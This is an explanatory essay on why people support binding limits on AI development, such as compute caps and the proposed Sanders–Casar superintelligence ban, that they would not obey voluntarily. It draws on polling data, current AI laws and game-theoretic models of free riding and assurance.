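# Why citizens support binding limits on AI development that they would not personally obey

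## What the public supports, and what obeying would mean

Supporting binding limits on AI development means wanting governments to restrict the building of more powerful AI systems by law, and to enforce that law on everyone, oneself included. In polls, majorities of Americans support such limits under some question wordings, as do about half of adults in several other rich countries. Many of these supporters also use AI and would keep using it if no law stopped them. A motorist can likewise want a lower speed limit on her own street and drive at the old one until the sign changes. A non-abstaining supporter is someone who backs a limit but does not follow it before it becomes law.

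A survey about face masks shows how common it can be for people to support requiring something they don't do themselves. In *Support for regulation versus compliance*, Kim, Carson and colleagues (2022) asked 2,000 Americans from the panel of the polling company YouGov two questions between 28 August and 4 September 2020. The first was whether they had worn a mask outside the home since the COVID-19 epidemic began. The second was whether they would support a regulation in their city or county requiring everyone to wear a mask whenever they left home, with fines for going without one in public buildings, parks and shops. Together, the answers divide respondents into four groups.

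| | Backed the mandate | Opposed the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Wore a mask | 60% | 17% |
| Wore no mask | 10% | 13% |

The non-abstaining supporters are the 10% who backed the mandate but wore no mask. They made up one in seven of the mandate's backers and more than two in five of the people who wore no mask. A larger group, 17%, wore a mask but did not want the government to require one.

Two separate polls could not have shown how large these groups were. If one had found that 70% of Americans backed a mandate and another that 77% wore masks, the share of Americans who backed the mandate but didn't wear a mask could have been anywhere from zero to 23%, even if both figures were right. To count these people, a pollster has to ask the same respondents both questions, and pollsters almost never ask people who support AI limits whether they would obey them.

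Kim and colleagues call the 10% "non-compliant supporters", which is an unfortunate name because the regulation in the question was a proposal, and nobody can fail to comply with a proposal. Some may have been breaking an existing mask order, since several states had one by that August, but Kim and colleagues do not report who lived under one. The survey measured voluntary abstention, which means refraining from an activity when no rule forbids it. Here the activity was going without a mask, so people who chose to wear one were abstaining. Compliance means obeying a rule that is in force, and people can comply without ever having abstained. Plenty of people who would never have worn a mask voluntarily will put one on to enter a shop that can fine them. Kim and colleagues think that a strict mandate with suitable messaging might get the 10% to comply, but that is a conjecture, since their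 survey has no data on what anyone did once a mandate took effect.

The people who backed the mandate but did not wear a mask were younger than the whole sample, with an average age of 37 against 48. They were also less likely to have been to college or to be registered to vote, and more likely to have lost a job since the epidemic began. Sixty-one percent of them agreed that masks help to reduce COVID-19, compared with 93% of the people who wore a mask and backed the mandate and 20% of those who did neither. So about three in five of the group had an obvious reason to want other people masked. That reason is weaker for the rest, who disagreed or were unsure, and Kim and colleagues did not ask anyone why they supported the mandate. They guess that some people were waiting for a stronger mandate or felt awkward wearing a mask when nobody around them did. Elsewhere in the paper they mention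 smokers who want higher cigarette taxes because they lack willpower, and a sentiment they say is not uncommon at city council meetings, "I don't recycle now, but everyone should recycle". These motives are quite different, and the group could include people with any of them.

The group is also small, at about 200 people (10% of 2,000), so any percentage within it could be off by seven points either way. And because people reported their own mask-wearing and had some reason to exaggerate it, the true share of supporters who went without masks was probably a little higher than 10%.

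### Training runs and compute thresholds

Unlike going without a mask, which anyone can do, the work that a limit on AI development would restrict is so large that almost nobody can do it.

A large training run is the computation that produces a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The developer starts with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A program shows the network a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real continuation and nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. It repeats this over trillions of words, on tens of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Engineers measure the total in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language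 models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. A good home graphics card that somehow sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the same job in roughly 32,000 years.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties or a prohibition apply. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can work out how many FLOP a training run will use before starting it, and an inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount.

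Current AI laws use thresholds to trigger duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.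 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

None of these laws limits the size of a training run. A company that does its testing and files its reports can train a model ten times larger next year, and another ten times larger after that. A true cap, which no legislature has enacted, would set a limit, L, and forbid every run above it. The cap's strictness, or policy level, would rise as L fell.

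On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a proposal to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Under the bill, as the sponsors summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no "person or entity" could develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. The United States would pursue international agreements to the same end, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation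 to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so a developer might not know that it had built one until the training run was over. With a FLOP cap, the developer would know in advance whether a run would break the limit. The bill's prohibition applies to every "person or entity", but only a small number of people have the chips to break it.

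### What the pollsters asked

A voter who tells a pollster that she wants AI regulated may mean the European duties, the Sanders–Casar ban, or a law about deepfakes, so the most useful poll is one that makes her choose between specific policies.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a polling organisation that specialises in AI, did so. As AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the design, voters chose between two policies at a time. Mandatory standards meant that companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, with guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. No regulation meant that all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users. The ban would bar systems more powerful than today's, and in its pairing with no regulation the institute presented it as temporary, lasting until research proved such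 systems safe. The results:

- Standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Standards beat the ban by 66% to 21%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The last line shows a majority for prohibition only when the alternative is no regulation at all. When the alternative was standards, the ban's share fell by two-thirds, from 63% to 21%. The institute interprets its results in much the same way, as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for a ban. It found the same pattern on data centers. Fifty-seven percent of voters would ban a local data center if the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38% would ban it if the alternative came with guardrails, though the ban was worded identically. Most of these voters wanted something closer in kind to the duties that Europe and California already impose than to a cap.

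In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This amounts to a safety standard if a demonstration is two years away, but a permanent ban if nobody ever manages one. Respondents did not have to say which they expected. They also had only a statement to agree or disagree with, not an opposing policy to choose, and this format usually produces higher agreement.

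The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64% of American adults wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it is shown to be safe and controllable or never developed. For "expert-level" AI, a less advanced category, 40% wanted a halt until the technology is proven safe and controllable, and 17% wanted it never developed. The poll also found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development. Only 5% wanted development as fast as possible. Half of Americans nonetheless expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards, according to the survey's executive summary.

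Data for Progress, a polling and advocacy group on the American left, tested the Sanders–Casar plan in the week after its announcement. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% of likely voters supported a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Sanders and Casar did not unveil the legislation until 23 September, two weeks later, so respondents were judging an outline before they could see the bill or read news of its prison terms.

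A few days after that poll, the research firm Public First polled Americans for the news outlet POLITICO and found much less support for a pause. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development to mitigate the risks, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know. Public First also asked the question in five other countries. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that respondents could say either that AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of its significant benefits. Support for the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the poll did not clearly establish majority support for a pause in any country.

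The two September results for the United States differ by 20 points, more likely because the polls were conducted differently than because people suddenly changed their minds. Data for Progress interviewed likely voters, and Public First interviewed all adults. One question described a bill that voters could support or oppose, and the other set the pause against an appealing alternative. In the Public First poll, 22% answered "don't know", while only 7% of the Data for Progress sample took neither side. Voters with no settled view will often support a bill that sounds reasonable.

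Other polls, including several of the most careful, concern AI in general and provide little evidence about views on training. Fox News (2026) found in May that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and that 80% would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. A voter could give both answers while thinking only about chatbots for children. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% gave that answer in June and July. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter were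 content with the pace. That question is about development but mentions no rule, so a person could answer "too quickly" and still oppose a binding limit.

The survey with the widest geographic reach has the same limitation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July, drew on interviews in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, people in all seven countries agreed that AI "requires regulation". Respondents then chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. They chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, a gap about four times as large as for either of the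 other features, though in China it was not statistically significant. This is good evidence about priorities, because respondents had to trade one feature against another. But the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, so they would bind employers, police forces and armies, which can use AI without training models themselves.

| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | Subject of the questions | Does the sponsor campaign for limits? |
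|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Development of more powerful AI | Yes |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025 | 14,239 adults, seven countries | AI at work, in policing and in war | No |
| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered US voters | AI regulation in general | No |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Development of more powerful AI | Sympathetic |
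| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 1,320 Americans | AI regulation in general | No |
| Data for Progress, via Common Dreams | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | The Sanders–Casar plan | Yes |
| Public First for POLITICO, via The Blaze | 13–15 Sept 2026 | 2,064 US adults, and over 2,000 in each of five other countries | A pause in AI development | No |
| AP-NORC, via Labow | 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI development | No |

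None of these questions, as the sponsors describe them, mentions a training run or a compute threshold. The closest term any of them uses is "development", which leaves respondents to work out for themselves what a company would be forbidden to do.

It also matters who sponsored the polls. The Future of Life Institute calls its findings "a clear mandate for policymakers" and accuses AI companies of obstructing safeguards. *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, reports majority support for AI regulation in the group's September 2025 poll of 1,700 voters. It also describes the group as leading a campaign against a federal block on state AI laws. The AI Policy Institute is harder to classify. It presents itself as an independent research body, and it published the result least convenient for advocates of a ban. But it also polls toss-up congressional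 districts and announces the findings under headlines such as "Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails" (AI Policy Institute, *New Polling*), which suggests that it produces them for candidates to read.

Polls sponsored by campaigners differ from other polls only on some questions. On whether government should regulate AI at all, Fox News and Annenberg find majorities about as large as the campaigners do. On a halt to development, the campaigners report 64% and 68% support, while POLITICO's pollster reports about half. The polls differ in both sponsor and wording, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the gap. Later, looser evidence is consistent with these results. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*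 (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of October that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent systems. A large majority of Americans probably want binding rules on AI, and about half would probably accept a stop on more powerful models when the alternative is to carry on.

### Who would have to obey

None of these polls has a second column for personal compliance, like the one in the mask survey, and it is not obvious what that column would measure. An ordinary citizen could not break a cap on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP even if she tried. "I support the limit but would not hold to it myself" makes sense only for someone in a position to do, or refuse to do, something the limit concerns. There are a handful of such positions, and they differ a good deal.

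- A user can abstain today by giving up the models whose further development she wants stopped. She could disobey a law only if it reached use, for instance by barring access to any model trained above the threshold. A cap on training alone gives her nothing to disobey.
- A parent decides whether a child may have a chatbot for homework or company. A minimum age would give parents a rule to enforce or to let slide.
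- An employee may be an office worker who uses an AI tool against the rules, or an engineer at a developer who helps to launch a run above the cap. The engineer is one of the few private individuals whom a ban on development could send to prison.
- A company abstains by holding back a training run while its rivals proceed. It disobeys by exceeding the cap, by disguising one large run as several small ones, or by renting chips to someone who does. If it moves the run to a country where the rule does not apply, it has broken no law and the run still happens, which is leakage.
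- A state can train models itself or permit its companies to. It can decline to enforce its own cap, or break a treaty that it has signed.

The citizens pollsters reach are nearly always users, often parents or office workers, and hardly ever people in the other roles on the list. For users, some evidence comes close to filling the missing column. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 63% of heavy AI users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who did not use it. Heavy users who want more regulation made up nearly a quarter of the whole sample. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society and 50% think it is good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, October 2026). These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 7%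 of the public must hold both views, and as many as 50% could.

These figures show that people can easily use AI and still want it regulated. But the heavy user differs from the man without a mask, who was doing the very thing the mandate would forbid. She is a customer of the companies whose training a cap would limit, and her subscription pays for a tiny part of the next training run. If a cap became law, she would have nothing to obey, though she might notice slower improvement or higher prices.

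People may support a limit that they don't follow while it is optional for several reasons. One explanation is that they benefit from their own activity but are harmed by everyone else's, so they would be better off if a rule bound everyone, but not if they stopped alone. Another is that they vote as citizens, for what they think is good for society, but buy as consumers, for what they think is good for themselves. The least flattering explanation is that supporting the law is easy because it would bind a few companies and affect most people little or not at all.

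## The view that people want others restrained

After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a serious head injury from a hockey stick in 1969, *Newsweek* reported on why professional players still didn't wear helmets. One player admitted that it was foolish but said he went without "because the other guys don't". If the league made helmets compulsory, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". The economist Schelling (1973) used this remark in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* to introduce an account of people who want a rule but don't follow it before it is imposed. Such a person need not be confused or insincere, since a rule that stops everyone can do him more good than harm.

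Bobby Hull, Chicago's star, said he went bareheaded out of vanity. Some players feared ridicule from opponents, and many believed that a helmet would make them play worse. EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, a lesson for economics students, models this belief about performance as a game between two teams. A team without helmets stays cooler, sees and hears slightly better and looks tougher, so it has an edge over a team with them. If both teams go without, the edge disappears and more players get hurt. Suppose each team cares more about winning than about safety. Its favourite outcome is that only the opponents wear helmets, followed by both teams wearing them, then neither, and last of all wearing them alone. Whatever the opponents do, a team does better bareheaded. So both teams go bareheaded, although each would prefer that both wore helmets. Game theorists call this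 a prisoner's dilemma.

Schelling extended the idea from two players to any number. He set four conditions, which in plain terms are:

1. Everyone faces the same two options, holding back or carrying on, with the same payoffs.
2. Each person does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.
3. Whichever option a person picks, she is better off the more of the others hold back.
4. There is a number k, greater than one, such that if at least k people hold back, they are better off than if everyone had carried on. If fewer than k hold back, they are not.

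The number k is the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by restraint. They may resent the people outside, who enjoy the same benefit and give up nothing, but they still prefer the coalition to no coalition. Since k is greater than one, a person who holds back alone gains nothing. Any single member would do better by leaving while the rest stayed, so something has to keep her in, and Schelling mentions an enforceable contract, coercion and a golden rule.

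The size of k depends on the activity. If shipowners want a lighthouse, k is however many it takes to split the cost, and it doesn't matter how many others use the light for free. With whaling, the boats outside the agreement matter most, because if enough of them hunt without limit, the boats that hold back can't benefit, however many there are. Whalers outside the agreement also catch more as the others cut back, so the temptation to leave grows as the agreement succeeds. A cap on large training runs would restrain AI developers, who probably resemble whalers more than shipowners, because a company that kept training while its rivals stopped could expect to gain their customers.

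A coalition that is good for its members can be bad for everyone else. Schelling points out that its members may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or firms building a monopoly. An agreement among AI developers to train smaller models could protect the public, or it could just spare the developers the expense of competing. Conditions 1 to 4 hold in both cases if we count only the developers.

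### Earlier versions of the argument

Economists had made the same point about saving long before Schelling wrote about helmets. William Baumol argued in *Welfare Economics and the Theory of the State* (1952) that a citizen who cares about future generations has little reason to invest for them on her own, because one person's contribution achieves so little, but could reasonably want the government to make everyone contribute, herself included. Amartya Sen developed the argument in a 1961 paper on the optimal rate of saving. His *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) distinguished this "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, from an "assurance problem", in which people would gladly cooperate if they could count on the others.

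In an invented example of the isolation paradox, 100 people can each consume one unit now or save it, and a saved unit grows into three units for people not yet born. Each person values a unit of her own consumption at 1, a unit of a living neighbour's at 0.1 and a unit for the unborn at 0.2. If she saves alone, she loses 1 and gains 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so she doesn't save. If a law makes all 100 save, she loses 1 from her own consumption and 9.9 from that of her 99 neighbours, but gains 300 × 0.2 = 60.

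Unlike the hockey player, who wants to avoid a head injury, this saver cares about people she will never meet, yet she won't act alone either. So the argument does not require supporters of a rule to be selfish. Someone who wants AI companies restrained for her grandchildren's sake can be in the same position as someone who fears for her own job.

However, a government cannot infer which policy to adopt from the isolation paradox alone. Some economists used the paradox to argue that governments should discount future benefits at less than the market rate when they assess public projects. Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, built a three-period model with the same assumptions about benevolence between generations and found that the market rate was correct whether or not the paradox existed. Similarly, a person could accept that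 AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and still doubt that a compute threshold is the right solution.

The best-known statement of the argument is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described herdsmen who share a pasture. Each adds animals because he keeps the whole profit from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought that appeals to conscience would fail and that the answer was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". People can agree to coercion without enjoying it, and Hardin observed that we "grumblingly" support taxes because the alternative is worse. Taxpayers may be the most common example of people who support a rule but would not follow it voluntarily, since many vote for taxes and almost nobody pays more than they owe.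 Hardin also worried about who would keep the enforcers honest, a problem that is easy to overlook when modeling a rule.

### A model with equal stakes

The following model is an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI.

Each person in a large population chooses how much of some activity to do. The amount is *a*. It could be how heavily an office worker relies on an AI tool in a firm that promotes whoever produces most, in which case a rule would bind employees. Or it could be how much computation a developer puts into its next model, in which case a rule would bind companies. Everyone has the same payoff:

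payoff = a − a²/2 − h × (average activity of the others)

The first two terms are what a person gets from her own activity. The more she does, the less each further bit adds, and at a = 1 doing more adds nothing. The last term is her loss from other people's activity, where h, the external harm, is the loss per unit of their average activity.

Without a rule, she cannot change what the others do, so the last term is a fixed loss that doesn't affect her choice. Increasing her own activity raises her payoff at a rate of 1 − a, which is positive until a reaches 1. She therefore chooses a = 1, and so does everyone else.

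Now suppose that she votes on a limit, L, that binds everyone and that everyone obeys. Each person would like to do more than L allows, so each does exactly L. The others' average is then L as well, and her payoff becomes

payoff = L − L²/2 − hL.

Raising L slightly changes this by 1 − L − h. The first part, 1 − L, is her gain from being allowed a little more, and h is her loss from the others' being allowed a little more. The two balance at

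L = 1 − h.

If h is 0.6, she votes for a limit of 0.4, although she would choose 1 for herself. The four possible combinations give her these payoffs:

| | The others hold to 0.4 | The others do as they like |
|---|---|---|
| She does as she likes | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| She holds to 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.28 |

When she decides what to do, she can't change what the others do, so she is choosing between two cells in the same column. Holding back leaves her 0.18 worse off in either column. When she votes, she is choosing between limiting everyone (0.08) and limiting nobody (−0.10). The limit makes her 0.18 better off, because she loses 0.18 of her own enjoyment but avoids 0.36 of harm from other people.

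Greater harm makes her vote for a stricter limit and leaves her unregulated conduct exactly as it was:

| External harm, h | What she does with no rule | The limit she votes for | What she would gain by breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (no restriction) | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.405 |

From h = 1 upward she wants a complete ban. An observer could not tell from behavior alone whether a woman thinks the activity harmless or would vote to ban almost all of it. The final column is less comfortable for supporters, because it shows that the stricter the limit a person wants, the more she would gain by breaking it once it was in place.

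In the model, someone can also prefer a moderate rule to a ban and a ban to no rule. With h at 0.6, her payoff is 0.08 under the limit of 0.4, zero under a complete ban and −0.10 with no limit. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters likewise ranked mandatory standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. This doesn't confirm the model, because those standards were not a looser version of the ban, and people often favour whatever sounds like the middle option.

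If a share s of the population holds to 0.4 while the rest stay at 1, the average falls by 0.6 × s, which is worth 0.36 × s to everybody. Those who hold back each give up 0.18, so they gain once s passes one half, which is Schelling's k for this case. A milder restraint needs fewer people. If the coalition held to 0.7, its members would gain once it covered a quarter of the population. This assumes that everyone has the same stake, which is plainly untrue of a rule on training runs.

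### When people would stop if others did

The model with equal stakes has a free-rider structure, in which each person does best by continuing, whatever the others do, though everyone would rather all stop than all continue. In an assurance structure, each person is content to stop once enough others have. In Schelling's example, a man may want to carry a gun if everybody else does, but be happy to leave it at home if nobody else does.

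Suppose that employees in a large office can use an AI tool that does their writing for them. Using it costs each of them 1, because their own skills decay, and that cost does not depend on what anyone else does. Refusing it costs 3 times the share of colleagues who use it, because the refuser falls behind them. If everyone uses the tool, a user loses 1 and a lone refuser loses 3, so nobody refuses. If nobody uses it, a refuser loses nothing and a lone user loses 1, so nobody starts. The tipping point is where the two costs are equal:

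3 × (share who use it) = 1, so share = 1/3.

People use the tool above one third but not below it. An office where everyone uses it can be stuck there even though every employee would vote for a ban, which would raise each person's payoff from −1 to 0. Once people generally obeyed the ban, nobody would want to break it.

Like the people in the free-rider model, these employees keep doing what they want a rule against. A survey with one question on conduct and one on policy could not distinguish the two groups, but a government would have to treat them very differently once a rule existed.

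In the free-rider model with h at 0.6, each person gains 0.18 by breaking the limit, including those who voted for it, so the expected penalty has to exceed 0.18 for as long as the limit lasts. If inspectors catch only one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 1.8, which is more than three times the 0.5 that a person gets from the activity with no limit. If the government stops enforcing the rule, everyone goes back to a = 1.

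The office needs enforcement mainly at the start. If an employee expects everyone else to keep using the tool, she loses 3 by refusing and 1 by using it, so only an expected penalty of more than 2 would make her stop. If she expects everyone else to stop, she needs no penalty. A credible announcement might therefore be enough, or strict enforcement until use drops below one third. The ban could then lapse and people would still abstain. The office can also tolerate some rule-breaking. If a fifth of employees keep using the tool, the others lose 0.6 by refusing, which is still less than the 1 they would lose by using it. If two fifths use it, the others lose 1.2 by refusing, so they start using it too. Schelling likewise distinguished better outcomes that are self-enforcing once people reach them from those that require coercion or an enforceable contract.

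Schelling also showed that population size alone can account for the difference between the structures. If restraint becomes attractive to everyone else only once a fixed number of people hold back, a large population can get past that number and a small one can't. The small population lacks "enough people to carry themselves over the hump" and is stuck in a prisoner's dilemma.

It is unclear whether the hockey players were free riders or needed assurance that others would wear helmets too. EconPort treats them as free riders, which is correct if a helmet really did put a player at a disadvantage. But the player in *Newsweek* said that he went without because the others did, and that nobody would mind a rule, which sounds more like a need for assurance. Later events don't settle the question. By EconPort's account, the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory from the 1979–80 season,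 but only for players who joined from then on. Only a few players still went without helmets by the early 1990s, and the last of them retired after the 1996–97 season. Those few evidently went without whether or not others did. EconPort doesn't report how many of the other older players took up helmets by choice and how many simply retired.

The rule may also have changed what people inferred from a helmet. A man who chose to wear one could look like a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Schelling thought motorcyclists wore helmets more gladly in states that required them. He also cites an article about high-school boys who would never rent a tuxedo on their own but liked the idea of having to. For people like this, a rule makes the behaviour less embarrassing as well as more common. Something similar could be true of AI. An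 employee who refuses an AI tool may look backward to her manager, and a developer that delays a training run may seem to investors to be falling behind. If a law required the restraint, managers and investors could not draw those conclusions from it.

Because a cap on training would bind AI developers and states, whether they are free riders or need assurance matters more than the same question about ordinary users. A developer that races only because it fears a rival will get there first could happily stop if the rival did, but one that would use the rival's pause to take the lead could not be trusted to stop without inspections and penalties. A state could be of either kind. Schelling raised the parallel with nuclear weapons in a footnote, adding that when weapons are concealed, nobody knows how many others are armed. A state that would stop if the others did must still be able to see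 that they have stopped. Counting chips and checking training runs might give such a state much of the reason to comply that penalties give a free rider.

### Choosing conduct and a rule together

The model with equal stakes is deliberately simple. Economists have published richer models, in which people differ and each person decides both how to behave and what rule to vote for. The closest to the question here is the model of stay-at-home orders during the COVID-19 pandemic in *Political Economy of Crisis Response* (Gitmez, Sonin and Wright, 2020).

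In their model, people have different incomes, and each can earn a fixed extra amount by going out despite the order. Going out raises a person's own risk of infection and everyone else's, including that of people who stay at home. Extra money matters less to people with higher incomes, so only people below a certain income go out.

Each person also has a preferred level of enforcement. Enforcement works like a fine that reduces the extra earnings from going out, and full enforcement removes them entirely, so everyone stays in. People who would stay in anyway want full enforcement, because they lose nothing by it and it keeps others in. The poorest people want no enforcement, because they need the money more than the safety. Someone on the dividing line, who doesn't mind whether she goes out or stays in, would lose nothing by having to stay in and would benefit if everyone else had to. She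 votes for full enforcement, and so do people slightly poorer than she is, who go out now and would continue until the police stopped them. Gitmez and colleagues state that some people who do not comply would vote for strict enforcement.

More invented numbers, chosen to satisfy the model's assumptions, give an idea of how large this group could be. Let incomes be spread evenly between 0 and 1, let the value of money be its square root, and let going out earn an extra 0.25. Let the expected cost of the disease to someone who catches it be 0.4. Let the risk of catching it be 0.9 times the share of people who go out for someone who goes out, and 0.1 times that share for someone who stays in. Then about half the population goes out. The poorest 37% want no enforcement, and the 13% between them and the dividing line go out and vote for full enforcement. (The resemblance to the 10% in the mask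 survey is a coincidence.)

The order already exists in this model, so people who go out are disobeying a rule, which goes further than failing to abstain voluntarily. The order is also harder to sustain than the limit in the equal-stakes model, where breaking the rule is worth 0.18 however many others obey. Here, going out becomes safer, and therefore more attractive, as more people stay in. Everyone in the model wants either full enforcement or none, a result that depends on a technical condition, roughly that staying in protects people well. This does not much resemble opinion on AI, where the most popular option lies between a ban and no limits.

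Gitmez and colleagues support part of the model with mobile-phone data showing that people in richer American counties cut their movements more after a local order. The data do not show how the people who kept going out would have voted, so that part of the model remains a deduction.

In *Externalities and the Erosion of Trust*, Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues (2023) start from precautions, such as wearing a mask, which protect the person who takes them as well as everyone else. With no rule, a person adds precautions until the benefit to her of a little more equals the cost:

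marginal benefit = marginal cost.

If she is choosing a minimum standard for everyone, and would have to raise her own precautions to meet it, the condition becomes

marginal benefit × (1 + x) = marginal cost,

where x is the share of the population that the standard would force to do more. The 1 stands for her own extra precautions and the x for other people's. If the standard would move nobody else, x is zero and she wants nothing stricter than what she already does. The more people it would move, the further her preferred standard rises above her own behaviour.

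Worry affects conduct differently in this model than in the one with equal stakes. When precautions protect the people who take them, those who are more worried take more precautions and also want a stricter rule. Most supporters of the rule should therefore already abstain, and in the mask survey most did, by 60% to 10%. In Daniele and colleagues' own 2020 survey in four European countries, people more worried about their health also reported obeying the emergency rules more. The claim that worry leaves conduct unchanged is therefore too strong for masks.

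This view may be closer to the truth for AI training. A woman who stops using a chatbot might protect her own writing skills, but she doesn't protect herself from a dangerous system that somebody else builds. If that danger is what worries her, she has no more reason to give up the chatbot than her unworried neighbour has, and people's use of AI should have little to do with their support for limits. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users of AI were only eight points less likely than non-users to say that the government had done too little to regulate it. A gap that small fits the idea, but it could have many other causes.

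### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics often say that people who support a rule they don't follow would stop the activity if they really thought it was harmful. These critics are accusing them of both inconsistency and selfishness, and the free-rider account is a defense only against the charge of inconsistency.

A person can consistently want everyone to stop and not want to stop alone. In the equal-stakes model, a limit on everyone takes her from −0.10 to 0.08, while stopping alone takes her to −0.28, so her interests favor the first and not the second. She is also not asking others to carry a burden that she refuses. Her best outcome, at 0.26, is one in which the others obey and she is exempt, but she votes for a rule that gives her 0.08. She may want the rule because it restrains others, but she knows when she votes that it will restrain her too.

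She would be a hypocrite if she asked for an exemption, claimed to abstain when she didn't, scorned other people for doing what she does, or voted for the rule and then quietly broke it. The model doesn't rule out the last of these, since breaking the rule is still worth 0.18 to her. A person who says "everyone should recycle" but doesn't recycle might mean that the city should require it, which is consistent, or that her neighbours should recycle while she does not, which is harder to defend.

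The accusation of selfishness is more serious. If she held to 0.4 on her own, she would lose 0.18, but her activity would fall by 0.6. Each unit of it does 0.6 of harm, spread so thinly that no single person notices, so others would gain 0.36 in total, twice her loss. Someone who gave strangers' losses the same weight as her own would hold back without any law. A free rider who supports a limit is consistent, but by her own reckoning she does more harm than good. She can't defend herself by saying her share is tiny, because the tiny harms add up to more than she gains.

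The people in the office have a much better defence. When everyone uses the AI tool, an employee who gives it up loses 3 instead of 1 without helping her colleagues, who each still lose 1. She has no moral reason to give it up until enough of the others are ready to join her, and the most useful thing she can do in the meantime is support the ban.

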